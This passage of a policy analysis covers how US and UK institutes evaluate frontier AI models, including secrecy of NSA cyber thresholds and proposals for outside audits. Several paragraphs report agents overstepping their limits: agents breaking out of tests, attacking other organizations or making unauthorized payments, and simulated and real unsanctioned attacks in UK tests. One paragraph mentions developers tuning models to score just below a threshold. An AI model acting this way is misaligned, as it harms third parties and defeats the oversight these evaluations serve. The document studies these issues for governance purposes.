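An Associated Press story of November 8, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), raised a separate concern about the center's independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said a White House office had become involved and the center's officials had recently been asked to report to it informally. Critics worried that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence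 and money.

The story gives no example of an altered finding, and its claim that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, given the three assessments since June. The story's evidence of institutional weakness is stronger. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also serves as the center's acting director. A center with a small budget and no permanent leader would find it hard to resist pressure over what it publishes.

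### What NIST still publishes

NIST has continued its work on methods in public. In July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a program to grade models on selected subjects using data exclusive to NIST.

In October, the center and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), guidance on what to do when an AI agent gets out of control during training or testing. It covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The definition would include an agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company, or one that made an unauthorized payment. It excludes agents that an attacker has tricked.

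Several of the guidance's ten voluntary practices apply directly to evaluations. An evaluator should give an agent access only to what its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and tell it clearly what it may not do. The evaluator should also plan for agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security around them. After an incident, it should keep the evidence, check that the containment works before restarting, notify the government and share information publicly.

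Even evaluators who never see a classified test can use this advice. It also shows that the NSA can publish guidance on AI when the subject allows it. In November, the center followed with a draft guide to uplift studies, which had a public comment period, unlike the classified cyber tests.

### The case for secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. A realistic task may contain a software flaw that criminals could exploit, and a record of how a model solved it could serve as instructions for an attack. Published tasks also lose their value once developers have trained models on them, which is why Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions private.

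Developers also have secrets to protect, and they may refuse to show the government an unreleased model if a competitor could learn about it through a records request. The executive order therefore includes a promise to protect confidential information. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

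Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. If the government published it, a hostile state would learn which abilities American officials consider dangerous, and a developer might adjust its model to score just below it. A developer that did not know the tasks would find this much harder to do reliably.

### Why a hidden threshold cannot be a shared standard

A shared standard lets different people apply the same rule and compare their results. Nobody outside the classified process can do that with the NSA's threshold, so an institute in another country cannot check its own results against it, and an outside researcher cannot point out any flaws in the test.

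In the earlier example, Developer A's model passed a 50% threshold for hacking ability with ten attempts per task but not with one. The number of attempts could also decide whether the NSA's threshold covers a model. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so A might learn which method the NSA used, but A's customers and a rival with a similar model would not.

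The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish how it scores them. The center already does this with PortBench, disclosing what the unreleased tasks involve, how it calculates the score and how many tokens an agent may use. The NSA could likewise publish the types of ability it tests, the number of attempts, the token limit and the way it calculates uncertainty. Other evaluators could then build comparable tests without the NSA revealing any software flaws. If publishing the exact threshold proved too risky, the NSA could let cleared outsiders check whether it was applying the threshold consistently.

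### Two proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has made two proposals that address different parts of this problem. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material.

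They also do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is covered. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money. A more serious weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already funds these centers. They would therefore be less independent of the government than of the companies, so they could not reassure people who fear political pressure.

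The same proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A bank or hospital that wants early access to a model has no public list of requirements. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the classified tests, so the security case for withholding them is weak.

The second proposal is the evaluation clearinghouse mentioned earlier. Companies would join voluntarily and fund it through fees. The clearinghouse, rather than the developer, would assign an accredited private auditor to each audit. The Federation of American Scientists compares this with the auditing of public companies, whose accountants answer to an independent board under government oversight.

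Neutral assignment would remove an auditor's incentive to please the developer in order to win the next contract. But membership would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political influence. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and asks Congress to make sure that the agencies can still oversee private auditors effectively.

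### Britain's different practice

The UK institute has no more power over developers than the American center, but it publishes more about their models. AISI released cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. In September, it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks compromise software that other people rely on.

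The institute also disclosed its own failure, the July cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organizations. It later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way and an account of its own security changes. These reports show that an institute that depends on voluntary access can still publish unwelcome findings about companies and about itself.

Because AISI and CAISI both publish, readers can also compare their findings, which they can't do with the NSA's results. In July, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's July assessment matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. That gap is within AISI's range, although the two institutes used different tests.

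But Britain's openness depends on the government of the day. Ministers could narrow what the institute publishes, as they narrowed its subject matter in 2025. Britain has not passed a law that would protect the institute's right to publish or require developers to give it access.

On November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated international agreement on such principles should come before a bill.

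The G20 includes China, which the Network of institutes does not, so the compact could reach developers who were not involved in writing the Network's guidance. But if governments promise only to support independent checks, developers could go on choosing who tests their models and what the public learns. Guaranteeing access for evaluators and publishing their methods would go further than the current British and American agreements, but each government would still have to put those promises into law before it could enforce them against a company.
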